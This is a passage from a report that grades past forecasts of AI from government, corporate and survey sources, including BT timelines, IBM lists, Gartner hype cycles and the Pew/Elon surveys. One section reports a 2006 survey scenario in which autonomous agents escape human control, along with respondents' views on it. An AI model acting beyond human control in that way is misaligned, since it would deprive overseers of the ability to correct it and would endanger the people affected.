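In the section on transport, Sharpe pointed out that human drivers get almost no practice at handling a crash, while software can learn from "millions of hours of simulated and real driving". Developers of driverless cars later trained their software in much the same way. Sharpe also saw that machines can copy what they have learned directly to one another, so a machine culture could accumulate experience much faster than a human one. AI developed in a similar way, since a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. But the report expected better computer tutors to come from detailed models of how people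 learn, and Sharpe did not suggest that a machine might learn to converse from millions of examples.

A common estimate put the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations a second (10^15 connections, each performing ten operations a second), which a £1,000 computer might match by 2030. Sharpe wrote that researchers agreed this comparison was too simple to show when computers would equal brains, because nobody knew how to organize so much power into intelligent behavior. But with enough power, they could at least work on that problem, and the result might be a "Cambrian explosion" of new systems, like the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago.

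Taylor drew a less useful conclusion from the same uncertainty. According to the overview, the challenge was no longer to supply more computing power but to make the best use of it. This was true in that deep learning also needed good network designs and a lot of data, but a funder who followed the advice would have been less likely to invest in scaling.

The hope that brain research would help was partly right. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had a layout that goes back to experiments on cats' visual systems around 1960. But this idea was already decades old in 2003, and the transformer owes little to neuroscience. The project also ended about three years before interest in deep networks began to revive.

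The idea of bringing the two kinds of scientist together has held up better. Geoffrey Hinton had already set up a unit at University College London in 1998 that combined brain theory with machine learning. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there before co-founding DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, in 2010. Foresight's project had more modest results. In the year after it ended, four research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, invited joint proposals and received 15. An independent study found three new research networks but concluded that it was too early to know their effect.

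Sharpe also listed tasks that people find easy but computers found hard: understanding a scene, understanding language, speech, picking things up, and planning a path across a room. Computers are now good at the first three, but robots still struggle to handle unfamiliar objects. Like ISTAG's team, Sharpe was wrong about phones. The report described the smartphone as "a passing phase" that would give way to computers the size of jewelry, coins and credit cards.

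The project gets a partial for capability, because Sharpe described self-driving cars, artificial companions and tutors, but not a general assistant that answers questions and writes programs. It gets a strong partial for mechanism, because Sharpe included both learning from data and growing computing power but connected them only loosely. Timing is a hit, because the 20 years ended in 2023 and anything still missing is only three years late. That grade may change, since exoskeletons (powered suits that help people move) and brain implants are still far from everyday use. Weight is also a hit, because the government chose cognitive systems as the new program's first subject and Sharpe called them "the future of systems". This hit counts for less than one from a broad survey, because a project about a single subject can hardly rank that subject low.

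### Delta Scan and Sigma Scan

In 2005 and 2006 the British government's new Horizon Scanning Centre compiled two broad sets of short papers on the next 50 years. Delta Scan covered science and technology, and Sigma Scan covered public policy and society. Together they contained nearly 250 papers.

The National Research Council examined Delta Scan as a possible model for an American forecasting system. The Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, helped collect ideas from more than 250 experts through workshops, interviews and wikis. It then worked with the British center to turn them into 100 papers, each with a one-sentence outlook and a short explanation. One paper said that governments, companies and consumers would probably use radio tags widely by 2015, and that people would be able to search online for a mislaid object. Warehouses and shops did use such tags by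 then. Finding lost keys by phone became common only after 2021, when Apple introduced its AirTag, which uses a different kind of radio signal.

The American committee liked the clear goals, the modest cost and the concise papers, which had helped officials set priorities. But it found the results "not particularly surprising". Most topics were technologies already well understood, and the papers had too little on wild cards and indirect effects. They presented a single view of the future, relied only on experts, and offered few signposts. The scan was also slow to update because the center had to repeat every step to issue a new forecast. TechCast, an American system the committee also reviewed, updated its forecasts whenever an expert entered a new estimate.

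None of the six themes that the institute drew from Delta Scan was AI. The nearest, "mathematical world", was about using computers to find patterns in enormous amounts of data. That is close to how deep learning works, but the theme's purpose was to help scientists understand nature and society, not to build machines that could talk or reason.

### The paper on rights for robots

When the government published the scans in December 2006, the press picked out one Sigma Scan paper, "Robo-rights: Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?". It suggested that robots might receive legal rights within 20 to 50 years if they became able to reproduce, improve themselves or think. They might then vote, pay taxes and perhaps do military service, and the state might owe them housing and "robo-healthcare". The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, said the scans were meant to stimulate debate.

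In April 2007 Owen Holland, a roboticist at the University of Essex, called the paper sensationalist and poorly informed. Alan Winfield, another British roboticist, thought that robot rights distracted from the more urgent question of how far people should trust robots that act by themselves.

The paper's forecast covers 2026 to 2056, so it is too early to call it wrong. No country lets a machine vote. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced, mainly for publicity, that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. The same year, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. People have begun to discuss the moral status of AI seriously, though they mostly discuss language models, which have no bodies and need no housing. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's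 conversational model was sentient, and Google fired him. In 2025 Anthropic began a research program on whether its models might have welfare that matters.

The paper raised a real question about 16 years before the question got serious news coverage, but applied it to the wrong kind of machine. Holland and Winfield were right that other problems were more urgent in 2007.

### Three designs compared

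| Exercise | Design | Capability | Timing | Mechanism | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTAG scenarios | Stories about users | Hit | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive Systems | Review of the science | Partial | Hit | Partial | Hit |
| Delta Scan and Sigma Scan | Broad scan | Partial | No mark | Partial | Miss |

The scans get no mark for timing because their boldest AI forecast is not yet due. They get partial marks for capability, mainly because of the robot paper, and for mechanism, mainly because of the theme of patterns in data.

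The stories were most accurate about what machines would be able to do, probably because a writer who follows a character through a coffee break has to describe what the machine does when the phone rings, while an expert asked about "natural interfaces" can use the phrase without explaining it. But a storyteller can also choose any year without defending it, and the more careful estimate of when the Dimitrios scenario would be possible came from the technical annex.

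Only the science review seriously addressed how machines would become intelligent, and its answer depended on who took part. Since most of the reviews were about the brain and the project aimed to bring the two fields together, it was unlikely to conclude that engineers mainly needed more data and bigger computers.

A broad scan can easily mention something important without helping readers recognize it, because a collection of 250 short papers doesn't show which ones matter. Journalists decided for themselves and singled out the paper about robots that vote.

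ISTAG's team imagined a machine that could talk on its owner's behalf, but gave it too little to learn from. A better forecast would have combined that machine with the millions of hours of experience that Sharpe imagined machines using to learn to drive cars.

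## Company forecasts

ISTAG and the British government's foresight staff wrote for officials. Companies published forecasts too, but theirs also had to interest customers. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, issued long timelines of future inventions. Every year IBM listed five innovations it expected within five years. Gartner, which advises businesses on what technology to buy, published an annual chart of expectations. The consultancy Coates and Jarratt wrote a study of 2025 for 18 large organizations.

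### BT's timelines

In the 1990s, BT's head of research, Peter Cochrane, kept a calendar of expected technologies. According to AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, a magazine article from about 1999, BT no longer saw itself as just a telephone company and wanted to advise other firms on the information age. It invited customers into its laboratory and ran war games with them. In one, three of a client's top employees joined three BT experts to design an imaginary company that would put the client out of business.

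Ian Pearson and Ian Neild later took over the timeline. Their *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) listed hundreds of developments, most with a range of about five years. They drew on the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and conversations with experts. They said that people often used the list to start workshops, and told readers to ask whether each entry was likely. In BT's announcement, *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), Neild said the timeline would help organizations design products for future customers.

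The table grades 12 of the 2005 entries. Late arrivals count from the last year of the range, which favors BT.

| Entry | Forecast | What happened by the end of 2026 | Grade | Timing error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that 95% of people can't tell from a person | 2006–2010 | GPT-4.5 passed a test with short typed chats in 2025 | Full | +15 |
| An AI passes a GCSE, the exam English pupils take at 16 | 2008–2012 | GPT-4 did well in similar exams in 2023 | Full | +11 |
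| A portable translator for simple conversation | 2008–2012 | Google offered one on phones in 2011 | Full | 0 |
| Synthetic speech as good as a human voice | 2008–2012 | Google came very close in 2017 | Full | +5 |
| Expert systems surpass average human learning and logic | 2011–2015 | Language models beat most people at logic problems but need far more examples to learn | Partial | At least +11 |
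| People notice AI as a cause of layoffs | 2013–2017 | BT itself said in 2023 that AI would replace about 10,000 jobs | Full | +6 |
| An AI gains a degree | 2013–2017 | Models pass university exams, but no university has awarded one a degree | Partial | At least +9 |
| Machines write most software | 2013–2017 | Coding agents write a great deal, but people wrote most software now in use | Partial | At least +9 |
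| Housework robots that fetch, carry, clean and tidy | 2013–2017 | Almost no household has one | None | At least +9 |
| Fully automatic cars | 2016–2020 | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 | Full | 0 |
| Basic rights for an electronic life form | 2016–2020 | No | None | At least +6 |
| An AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | No, though Albania named a chatbot a minister in 2025 | None | At least +6 |

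The strict rate is 50 percent, the lenient rate 75 percent, and the median timing error at least 7.5 years. These figures overstate BT's accuracy, because the 12 graded entries are among the more sober on the list. The section on artificial intelligence and artificial life has more than 60 entries, including "smart yoghurt", a colony of linked bacteria as intelligent as a person, in the 2020s. The first grade in the table is also slightly generous. AIRIC's *AI timeline* dates the passing of the Turing test to 2025, but a judge with more time or more experience of chatbots could do better than the judges in that test.

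Neild and Pearson expected AI to progress through education one stage at a time, as a student does: a GCSE by 2012, an A level by 2015, a degree by 2017, a master's by 2020, and a PhD and a Nobel Prize in the 2020s. Language models skipped most of these stages. GPT-4 could pass school exams and the American bar exam when it was released. The Nobel Prize forecast runs until the end of 2029. The Open University's *A short history of AI* notes that the 2024 physics prize honored pioneers of artificial neural networks, but this doesn't meet the forecast because the winners were people.

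BT's forecasters mostly moved their AI dates later between editions. Around 1999 they expected computers to write their own software within about five years, but in 2005 they moved the date to 2013–2017. They also moved housework robots from 2010 to 2013–2017. Cochrane had concluded that technology was speeding up because some developments on an older list were arriving early. That was a fair description of networks and chips at the time, but the forecast dates for AI were slipping, as they did in Japan's surveys.

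BT was unusually clear about how much AI would matter. In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000) expected machines to match human intelligence overall before 2020 and then to produce most new knowledge, some of which people would not understand. As machines took over physical and mental work, people would move into a "care economy" based on human contact. The date was wrong, but BT expected wider effects than RAND's specialists, who were far more careful about feasibility and thought in 2006 that a robotic scientist would affect only one of 12 sectors.

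Neither Pearson nor Cochrane explained how machines would learn so much. Apart from "optical neuro-computers", the only 2005 entry on neural networks has them managing patients' appointments. Cochrane thought intelligence would "spontaneously erupt" from computers once there were enough of them, with enough connections and randomness. His forecast relied on size and included no idea of what the machines would be trained on. BT gets a hit for capability and weight, and a partial for timing and mechanism.

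### IBM's five-year lists

IBM's "Next Five in Five" series began in the winter of 2006–07. eWeek's *IBM Offers Sneak Preview of ITs Coming Attractions* (2007) reported that IBM chose five projects from the hundreds in its laboratories, picking those it thought would change people's lives. George Pohle of IBM told journalists they were "practical innovations that we are working on today", according to IT World Canada's *IBM Labs unveil*. The Israeli science site Hayadan reported that IBM also used ideas from InnovationJam, a large online brainstorm it had organized. Charles King, an outside analyst, told eWeek that the choices reflected commercial opportunities for IBM.

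The list included a forecast that live speech translation would be on the market by 2012. IBM already had a working prototype called MASTOR. Fox News' *IBM Strives for Superhuman Speech Tech* described a program that ran on an ordinary PC or a handheld computer and relied on statistical analysis of language. It reduced a sentence to concepts and built a new sentence from them in the other language. According to Datamation, a version for American soldiers and Iraqi civilians displayed the words in both languages so that speakers could check them. The magazine Speech Technology noted that MASTOR combined IBM's existing research in speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation and the interpretation of meaning.

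IBM's date was right. Google put a translator for spoken conversation on phones in 2011, and the Japanese operator NTT Docomo began translating live phone calls in November 2012. Both services made many mistakes, but IBM had only forecast a product. Japan's experts of 1997 had made a much harder forecast for the same year, that phone translation would be as good as an interpreter's.

IBM's predictions about assistants also did well. Its first list included mobile phones that learn their owners' habits, and in 2012 Google introduced an assistant that used people's searches and location to guess what they wanted to know next. In late 2008 IBM predicted that people would talk to the web and it would talk back, and Siri arrived three years later. But the 2008 list also included digital shopping assistants in fitting rooms, which few shoppers have seen.

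IBM's December 2012 list was entirely about machine perception, with one forecast for each of the five senses. For sight, IBM predicted that computers trained on many examples would recognize what a picture shows and help doctors spot disease. By early 2017 a deep network at Stanford could classify photographs of skin cancer about as well as dermatologists. The forecasts for the other senses did much worse. Phones still can't convey the feel of a fabric or smell an illness on someone's breath. Developers had a huge supply of labeled photographs for training vision systems, but nothing comparable for smell or touch.

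IBM drew on work in its own laboratories, but its forecasts still followed fashion. It was investing in virtual worlds in 2007, and one of its first five innovations was a 3-D internet that most people still don't use. IBM also didn't announce everything it was building, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about a project that may embarrass it. Its researchers began work in 2007 on Watson, the program that would win *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *IBM Reveals Five Innovations that Will Change Our Lives* (2007), published that December, opened with smart energy for the home and did not include a question-answering machine.

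IBM's forecasts get a hit for timing and a partial for capability, mechanism and weight. Several of the innovations IBM predicted depended on AI, but it presented them as improvements to phones, shops and medicine.

### Gartner's hype cycles

Gartner's clients mostly wanted to know when to buy a technology. Its hype cycle is a curve of expectations over time, with five stages: a "technology trigger", a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream adoption begins. Gartner places each technology on the curve and estimates how many years it needs to reach the plateau. By the hype cycle's twentieth anniversary, Gartner was assessing more than 2,000 technologies in 119 areas (Gartner 2014), though the chart for emerging technologies remained the best known.

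Gartner's consultants place technologies on the hype cycle curve by judgment, not measurement, and later revise the placements. In 2008 they expected cloud computing to reach the plateau within two to five years, but by 2012 they expected it between 2014 and 2017. Michaelson (2014), in *The Trough Of Despair And The Slope Of Enlightenment*, traces the curve itself to a 1992 article by Fosdick, who made a general observation about how software technologies spread but did not test it.

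Speech recognition was on Gartner's first hype cycle chart, in 1995. In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany lists it among technologies that seemed nearly ready but took decades longer to mature. It was still only approaching the plateau on the 2014 chart, according to New Electronics' *20 years of the Hype Cycle*. WHYY's *Believe the hype* described a chart on which it was the only technology on the plateau, and interviewed Eliot Spindel, a quadriplegic programmer for whom even the early versions had been revolutionary. A product can therefore be valuable to some people for 20 years before Gartner calls it mature.

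Gartner's chart tracked speech recognition as a product, so it could not show why the technology finally improved. From about 2010, researchers replaced many of the older statistical methods with deep networks, and error rates fell sharply.

Other language technologies appeared much later in the cycle. APMdigest's *Gartner Releases 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* mentions software that analyzes speech and text, and the same chart also included autonomous vehicles, mobile robots and big data. In 2014 Gartner put answering questions in natural language at the peak of inflated expectations. This was a good forecast, because many companies released chatbots over the next few years and most were disappointing. But OpenAI built ChatGPT on language models, which had developed separately, rather than by slowly improving those chatbots, as the slope of enlightenment would suggest.

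Gartner was less perceptive about speech translation, which it still placed at the technology trigger in 2014, at least five years from starting to enter mainstream use. IBM had promised the same technology for 2012, but meant only that people would be able to buy it, so both companies can claim to have been right.

Machine learning did not appear on Gartner's emerging technologies chart until 2015, three years after a deep network won the ImageNet contest. KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015) announced the change as "Big Data is Out, Machine Learning is in". By then Gartner thought machine learning was already past its peak. The technology critic Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the chart's slope of enlightenment in 2006 without any earlier peak, and that other technologies vanish between editions.

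Machine learning did not appear on the hype cycle chart until 2015. The omission is understandable in a buyer's guide, because for most of the period machine learning was a technique inside other products, such as spam filters and search engines, and clients could not buy it separately. Microsoft and Amazon both began selling it as a general service in 2015. The hype cycles get a partial for capability and a miss for mechanism. They get no mark for weight, because the chart tracks maturity, not importance, and none for timing, because this report follows too few of the chart's technologies to judge.

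### A study of 2025 for 18 sponsors

Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines published *2025* in 1997, after a three-year project at Coates and Jarratt. According to Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, the project was supposed to influence its sponsors' decisions about research and development. The sponsors, he wrote, knew that futurists prefer a range of possibilities but insisted on a best guess. So the team wrote 83 "highly probable" statements about 2025 and 24 that it considered slightly less probable.

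Hines checked all 107 in 2009, about halfway to 2025. The table adds the outcome for the seven that deal most directly with intelligent machines.

| Statement for 2025 | Hines in 2009 | Position at the end of 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is "smart", meaning it responds to its surroundings | On track | Many appliances and cars, but few ordinary objects | Partial |
| Robots are commonplace in factories, farming, building, mining and elsewhere | On track | Common in factories and warehouses, rare on building sites | Partial |
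| Totally automated factories are common | Needs a boost | A few exist | None |
| Translation works for many practical vocabularies, in text and to a lesser extent in speech | On track | Yes, and for most everyday language | Full |
| Expert systems develop until machine learning mimics or surpasses human learning | Needs a boost | Machines rival people in many skills, but not through expert systems | Partial |
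| Tens of thousands of miles of highway can communicate with vehicles, or soon will | Needs a boost | Cars carry their own sensors instead | None |
| AI helps professionals and ordinary workers, does routine tasks, checks software and teaches | On track | Language models do all of these | Full |

The strict rate is 29 percent and the lenient rate is 71 percent. The last statement is one of the best short forecasts of AI in any of these exercises, because it reads like a list of what people used language models for in 2025. AI was improving even at the routine tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a best score of 72.6 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, up from 24.5 percent when forecasters made their predictions for the year. But the team had placed this statement among its less probable ones, at number 97 of 107.

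The statement on learning is harder to grade. It gave the example of a toaster that knows who likes white bread toasted darker, and predicted that some learning would come from experience, as it does in infants. In 2009, Hines judged "mimic" on track but not "surpass", and decided that the forecast needed both. The original says "mimic or surpass", so a literal reading would have given it a better grade. The forecast still earns only a partial, because expert systems were the wrong foundation and machines need vastly more examples than an infant does.

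All four statements that Hines rated as on track at the halfway check came about at least in part, while only one of the three rated as needing a boost did. Seven statements are too few to prove much, but a sponsor who reread the list in 2009 would have had some idea of which forecasts to keep.

Hines was less careful with the overall score. Hines counted 66 percent of the 107 statements as on track and compared this with a 1997 review by Edward Cornish, who had found 23 of 34 old forecasts correct, or 68 percent. But Cornish graded forecasts about 30 years after publication, while most of Hines's still had 16 years to run. More than a dozen fellow futurists also scored the statements on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.42 against Hines's 4.05. They were more optimistic than Hines only in the automation and information technology category.

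BT seems to have borrowed from this study. Its 2005 timeline includes "universal monitoring of business transactions" and an understanding of the "genetic, chemical and physiological bases of human behaviour", both almost word for word from Coates's team. The entry on expert systems that surpass human learning is also close. Another entry, AI that imitates the brain's thinking processes by 2017, matches a topic in Japan's 1992 survey, including the year. Agreement among old forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because some forecasters were copying others.

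The study gets a partial for capability and mechanism, a hit for timing and a miss for weight. The timing grade is provisional because any forecast not yet met is only a year late. The grade for weight is a miss because only two of the 107 statements mention AI by name.

### Writing for customers

Firms tended to imagine intelligence as a feature of products they could sell. Coates's team described an intelligent toaster and IBM an intelligent phone, while Neild and Pearson's timeline listed clever dolls, toy soldiers, light bulbs and kitchen appliances. A single system that could draft a contract, explain a disease and repair a program did not fit any product line in 2005. Pearson came closest to predicting such a system when writing about the whole economy rather than individual inventions.

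A forecast's purpose also affected how bold it could be. Neild and Pearson wanted to start arguments in workshops, so an absurd entry did them little harm, and they could include AI when many researchers avoided the term. IBM had customers and shareholders who might hold it to its promises, so it stayed within five years of what it could demonstrate. This helped its timing, but its lists left out most of what happened after 2017.

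Building a technology gave a firm good evidence that it could work. IBM knew from MASTOR that a handheld computer could translate a conversation, while outsiders could only guess. But IBM did not know who would profit, and most of the services people came to use on their phones were from other companies.

Even a firm with full control of a technology could badly misjudge how long people would take to change. BT owned Britain's old telephone network and had already begun to replace it when the 2005 timeline came out. Neild and Pearson expected the last call on the old network between 2006 and 2010. In 2024 BT postponed the shutdown again, to January 2027, partly because many elderly and disabled customers still relied on emergency alarms connected to the old lines.

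## The Pew and Elon University surveys on the internet in 2020

BT and IBM published their own forecasts, while the Pew Research Center in Washington and Elon University in North Carolina collected other people's. In 2004 Pew and Elon began a series of surveys called "The Future of the Internet". The first covered the following ten years. In the next four, carried out between 2005 and 2011, they asked what life with the internet would be like in 2020.

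### How the surveys worked

The organizers started with people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. They added others with a stake in its development, and by 2010 they were also recruiting by email, Twitter and Facebook. Respondents included David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's early engineers, and Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, but also students, librarians and marketing consultants. Claburn (2008) put "experts" in quotation marks in a trade press report, *The Internet In 2020*, and complained that Pew had not made clear what it meant by expertise.

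In 2006 and 2008, respondents read a short scenario, agreed or disagreed with it, and explained why. In 2010 and 2011 they chose between two opposite scenarios. The organizers combined several claims in one scenario to start arguments, and the Pew Research Center acknowledged that many people agreed with one part and disagreed with another. *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) says the organizers mainly wanted the written comments, not the votes.

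The percentages describe only the people who answered. Respondents chose whether to take part, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Different people answered each time, so a shift between surveys may not reflect a change of opinion. Someone who thought a scenario slightly more likely than not counted the same as someone who was certain. The comments are more useful than the percentages because they show what people who worked with the internet expected and how they reasoned.

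The table shows the four questions closest to AI. The grades apply to the most common answer, judged at the end of 2020.

| Survey | Respondents | Scenario for 2020 | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nearly 750 | Autonomous technology escapes human control | 42% agreed; most disagreed | Right |
| 2008 | 1,196 | People talk to their devices and type in the air | 67% agreed, 19% disagreed | Partly right |
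| 2010 | 895 | The Semantic Web makes a clear difference to ordinary users | 41% yes, 47% no | Mostly right |
| 2011, published 2012 | 1,021 | Big data is good for society in nearly all respects | 53% good, 39% bad | No grade |

### Machines beyond control

In the 2006 scenario, "intelligent agents" would take over some activities, such as surveillance and security, so completely that they created new dangers. People would not recognize these dangers until it was too late to reverse them. Forty-two percent of respondents agreed, which Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet* called one of the survey's major surprises.

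According to Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006), many engineers and computer scientists disagreed, while many sociologists and officials took the danger seriously. Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, pointed out that people could always pull the plug. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it was always about 20 years away. Simon Woodside, who ran a Canadian software company, thought true AI was still 50 to 100 years off.

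The majority was right about 2020, as far as anyone can tell. The scenario is hard to grade because a danger that people fail to recognize in time might not have been visible by then.

Some of the best comments described more ordinary ways of losing control. Leigh Estabrook of the University of Illinois wrote that people always have control but often give it up, as when an airline agent says the computer won't allow something. Henry Potts of University College London cited the unwanted effects of stock traders' software and expected more like them. In May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Paul Saffo of the Institute for the Future feared that machines would become intelligent sometime after 2020, a date that looks right so far, and would then treat people as pets.

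The organizers returned to the subject in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They asked whether AI systems would be designed by 2035 to let people easily control most of the decisions that technology helps them make. The blog beSpacific reported that 540 people responded. This time a majority, 56 percent, were pessimistic, though the question and many of the respondents were different.

### Talking and typing in the air

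The 2008 scenario contained four claims: the most common devices would have prominent voice recognition, people would be used to hearing others dictate in public, a small device would provide a full-size virtual keyboard on any flat surface, and "air-typing" would be a common sight. The first claim came true, since nearly every smartphone had a voice assistant by 2020. Dictating in public was still fairly unusual, and neither virtual keyboards nor air-typing ever became common.

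Elon University's *The 2008 Survey* (2008) also gives separate figures for 578 respondents it classed as experts, 64 percent of whom agreed, compared with 67 percent of all respondents. The comments were more divided than the votes. People split about evenly on whether voice recognition would succeed, but most expected touch to do well. The full report by Elon University (2008) attributed that expectation largely to the iPhone, released the year before.

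Alexander Halavais, who studied social computing at Quinnipiac University, was more accurate than the scenario. He expected people to use voice for simple commands on the move, at home and in cars, and called air-typing "just silly". Rafik Dammak, a software engineer in Tunisia, doubted that voice interfaces would mature without "a big technology shift". That shift began about two years later, when speech researchers turned to deep neural networks.

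The scenario treated speech as a replacement for the keyboard. A respondent could agree with all of it without expecting computers to understand the words they recognized.

### The Semantic Web

The 2010 question was much closer to machine understanding. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, had spent more than a decade promoting a successor called the Semantic Web. People write ordinary web pages for other people, and in 2001 a computer could do little with the text except search it for words. Berners-Lee wanted web authors to add labels that a computer could use to interpret the text.

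A clinic, for example, might publish two labeled statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

- Dr. Lopez – works at – Hillside Clinic
- Hillside Clinic – offers – physical therapy

A shared vocabulary, called an ontology, would define the terms and how they relate, for instance that physical therapy is a kind of medical treatment. A program could then deduce that Dr. Lopez works at a place that offers medical treatment, even if that isn't written on any page. But someone had to create the labels, by hand or by converting a database, and different websites had to use compatible vocabularies.

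Berners-Lee and two coauthors described the result in *Scientific American* in 2001. In their story, Lucy asks her software agent to arrange physical therapy for her mother. The agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated providers within 20 miles that the insurance covers, and compares their free appointments with the family's calendars. Her brother Pete dislikes the first plan because the hospital is across town, so his agent searches again. The story describes well what people now want from AI agents, which can do much of it by reading ordinary web pages.

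The plan had critics from the start. In 2001 the writer Cory Doctorow listed seven obstacles to reliable labels, including that people are lazy, people lie, and there is more than one way to describe something. In 2003 Clay Shirky, who also wrote about the internet, argued that the plan needed too much coordination and that most real information does not fit neat chains of logic.

In 2011 the main search engines agreed on a common vocabulary for labels, which shops and recipe sites adopted because it improved how their pages appeared in search results. In 2012 Google began showing boxes of facts drawn from a large database of labeled information. Ordinary users noticed those boxes, but the web of cooperating agents never arrived, so the 47 percent who expected disappointment were mostly right.

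The 371 respondents who had regularly taken part in the surveys did better than the rest, expecting disappointment by 52 percent to 38. The published totals imply that the other 524 split roughly 43 percent each way.

### Labels or understanding

Both 2010 scenarios were about whether Berners-Lee's plan would succeed. A respondent who expected computers to understand ordinary text without labels had no suitable answer. The organizers had in effect combined two questions: whether people would label the web, and whether computers could make sense of it if they didn't.

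Many skeptics were right to doubt the plan but underestimated progress in AI. Chris Dede of Harvard thought the plan depended on solving difficult AI problems and saw no reason to expect breakthroughs on them in the next decade. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft called it the latest in a long line of futile AI projects and did not expect it even by 2030. Charlie Martin, a technology journalist, thought the problem would not be solved until computers were conscious. But in October 2019 Google began using BERT, a language model that had learned from unlabeled text, to interpret searches. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, also within the survey's period.

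Larry Press, a professor of information systems in California, came close to explaining why labels lost out. Press observed that successful applications tend to need no extra work from the people who supply the data. For example, people put links in their pages to help readers, and Google uses those links to rank pages. Language models took this further by learning from text people had already written for one another. They also cope better with ambiguity. Andy Oram, an editor at the technology publisher O'Reilly, worried about having to distinguish webbed feet from the World Wide Web, which a language model can usually do from the surrounding words.

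### Comments nearer the mark

Several people distinguished the Semantic Web's goal from its method. César Córcoles, who taught at the Open University of Catalonia, expected computers to obtain meaning "more out of data mining and other statistical techniques", and thought most users would benefit without noticing. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, wrote that AI would achieve many if not all of the Semantic Web's goals, but that the Semantic Web was the wrong way to achieve them. Bernie Hogan of the Oxford Internet Institute also trusted machine learning more than labels.

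Ismael Peña-López, a law lecturer and colleague of Córcoles, came closest to anticipating scaling. Nearly three years before deep learning's breakthrough, Peña-López suggested that it might become worthwhile to replace clever algorithms with brute-force ones, because more data and computing power might work better than labels. This would earn a hit for mechanism, or close to one.

Cameron Lewis, a program manager at Arizona's health department, expected software to learn to read a text and work out its meaning, so that nobody would need to code the context by hand. As evidence, Lewis cited a cheap games-console camera that could already correct a player's yoga poses. Anderson and Rainie printed this comment with those of the skeptics, under a heading about AI's poor track record.

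Patrick Tucker, an editor at *The Futurist* magazine, predicted that search would become a conversation with an AI, and then a spoken one, well before 2020. His timing was at least two years too early, but few forecasts of the time described the product better.

None of these comments mentions neural networks, and they are much easier to find now that we know what to look for. A reader in 2010 would have seen them among dozens of others, including a confident promise that the Semantic Web would bring an "age of knowledge". Like the medians in Japan's Delphi surveys, the percentages did not show that a minority had a better idea.

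### Big data

The final question appeared in July 2012, about two months before a deep neural network won the ImageNet contest. Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012) reproduces its two scenarios. In the optimistic one, people and machines analyze huge data sets to follow events in real time, project outcomes and understand the world better. In the pessimistic one, the data give people false confidence in their predictions, and powerful institutions misuse the data.

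I have not graded the vote, because it was about whether big data would be good or bad for society, and people could still disagree about that after 2020. In both scenarios, people analyze data for insights, and neither scenario includes using data to teach a machine a skill, such as writing or translation. Some respondents had noticed early signs of this, though. Jerry Michalski, a consultant, said that Google had used big data to find "remarkably simple answers" to spell checking and translation.

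An example that two respondents praised, Google's use of searches to track flu outbreaks, ended up supporting the pessimists. The following winter, Google's system greatly overestimated the number of cases in the United States, and in 2015 the company stopped publishing its estimates.

In the signed comments that Elon University published, Christian Huitema, a senior engineer at Microsoft, identified unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the examples, as the hard part. Huitema thought it would take much more than ten years to extract real knowledge from big data sets that way. This was the right problem, but Huitema overestimated the time it would take, as GPT-3 arrived less than nine years later. Jeffrey Alexander, a policy analyst at SRI International, judged the timing better. Alexander thought 2020 was too soon for true AI but warned that machine learning might later become so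 effective that it "crowds out human judgment".

Together, the surveys get a partial for capability, because the scenarios included voice interfaces and software agents but not a machine that could write or program, and a partial for mechanism, because of the big data question. They get a miss for weight because only one scenario, of the seven in 2006, was directly about intelligent machines. They get no mark for timing because the organizers set the date.

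### The organizers look back

*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) checked eight of the old predictions in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out. None of the eight came from the four questions in the table. One was that the internet would make people more intelligent, which 81 percent of respondents had expected in 2010. Another was that it would make people more tolerant, which 56 percent had doubted in 2008.

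The review's interviews are more useful than its verdicts. Vogels and colleagues mostly went back to people whose forecasts had held up, so they learned more about good guesses than about why others went wrong. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future was an exception, admitting that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Cascio said futurists had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind and confused the mind with intelligence.

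The review touched on language technology through a 2006 question about whether English would displace other languages online. Some respondents had expected translation software to solve the problem, and Google released its translation service a few weeks after the survey closed. Clark had predicted more modestly that people would use translation more for simple purposes. In the 2020 interview, Clark recalled that engineers could already send video over the internet in the mid-1980s but had to wait for networks with enough capacity. New uses then spread surprisingly quickly, and Clark advised forecasters to be careful about assuming that something won't happen.

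## What AI and language researchers expected of their own field

A few respondents to the Pew and Elon surveys expected computers to get meaning from statistics instead of labels that people add by hand. Researchers in machine translation had been arguing about much the same choice for years. In September 2001, some of them met in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, to plan the next decade of their own work.

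### A roadmap for machine translation

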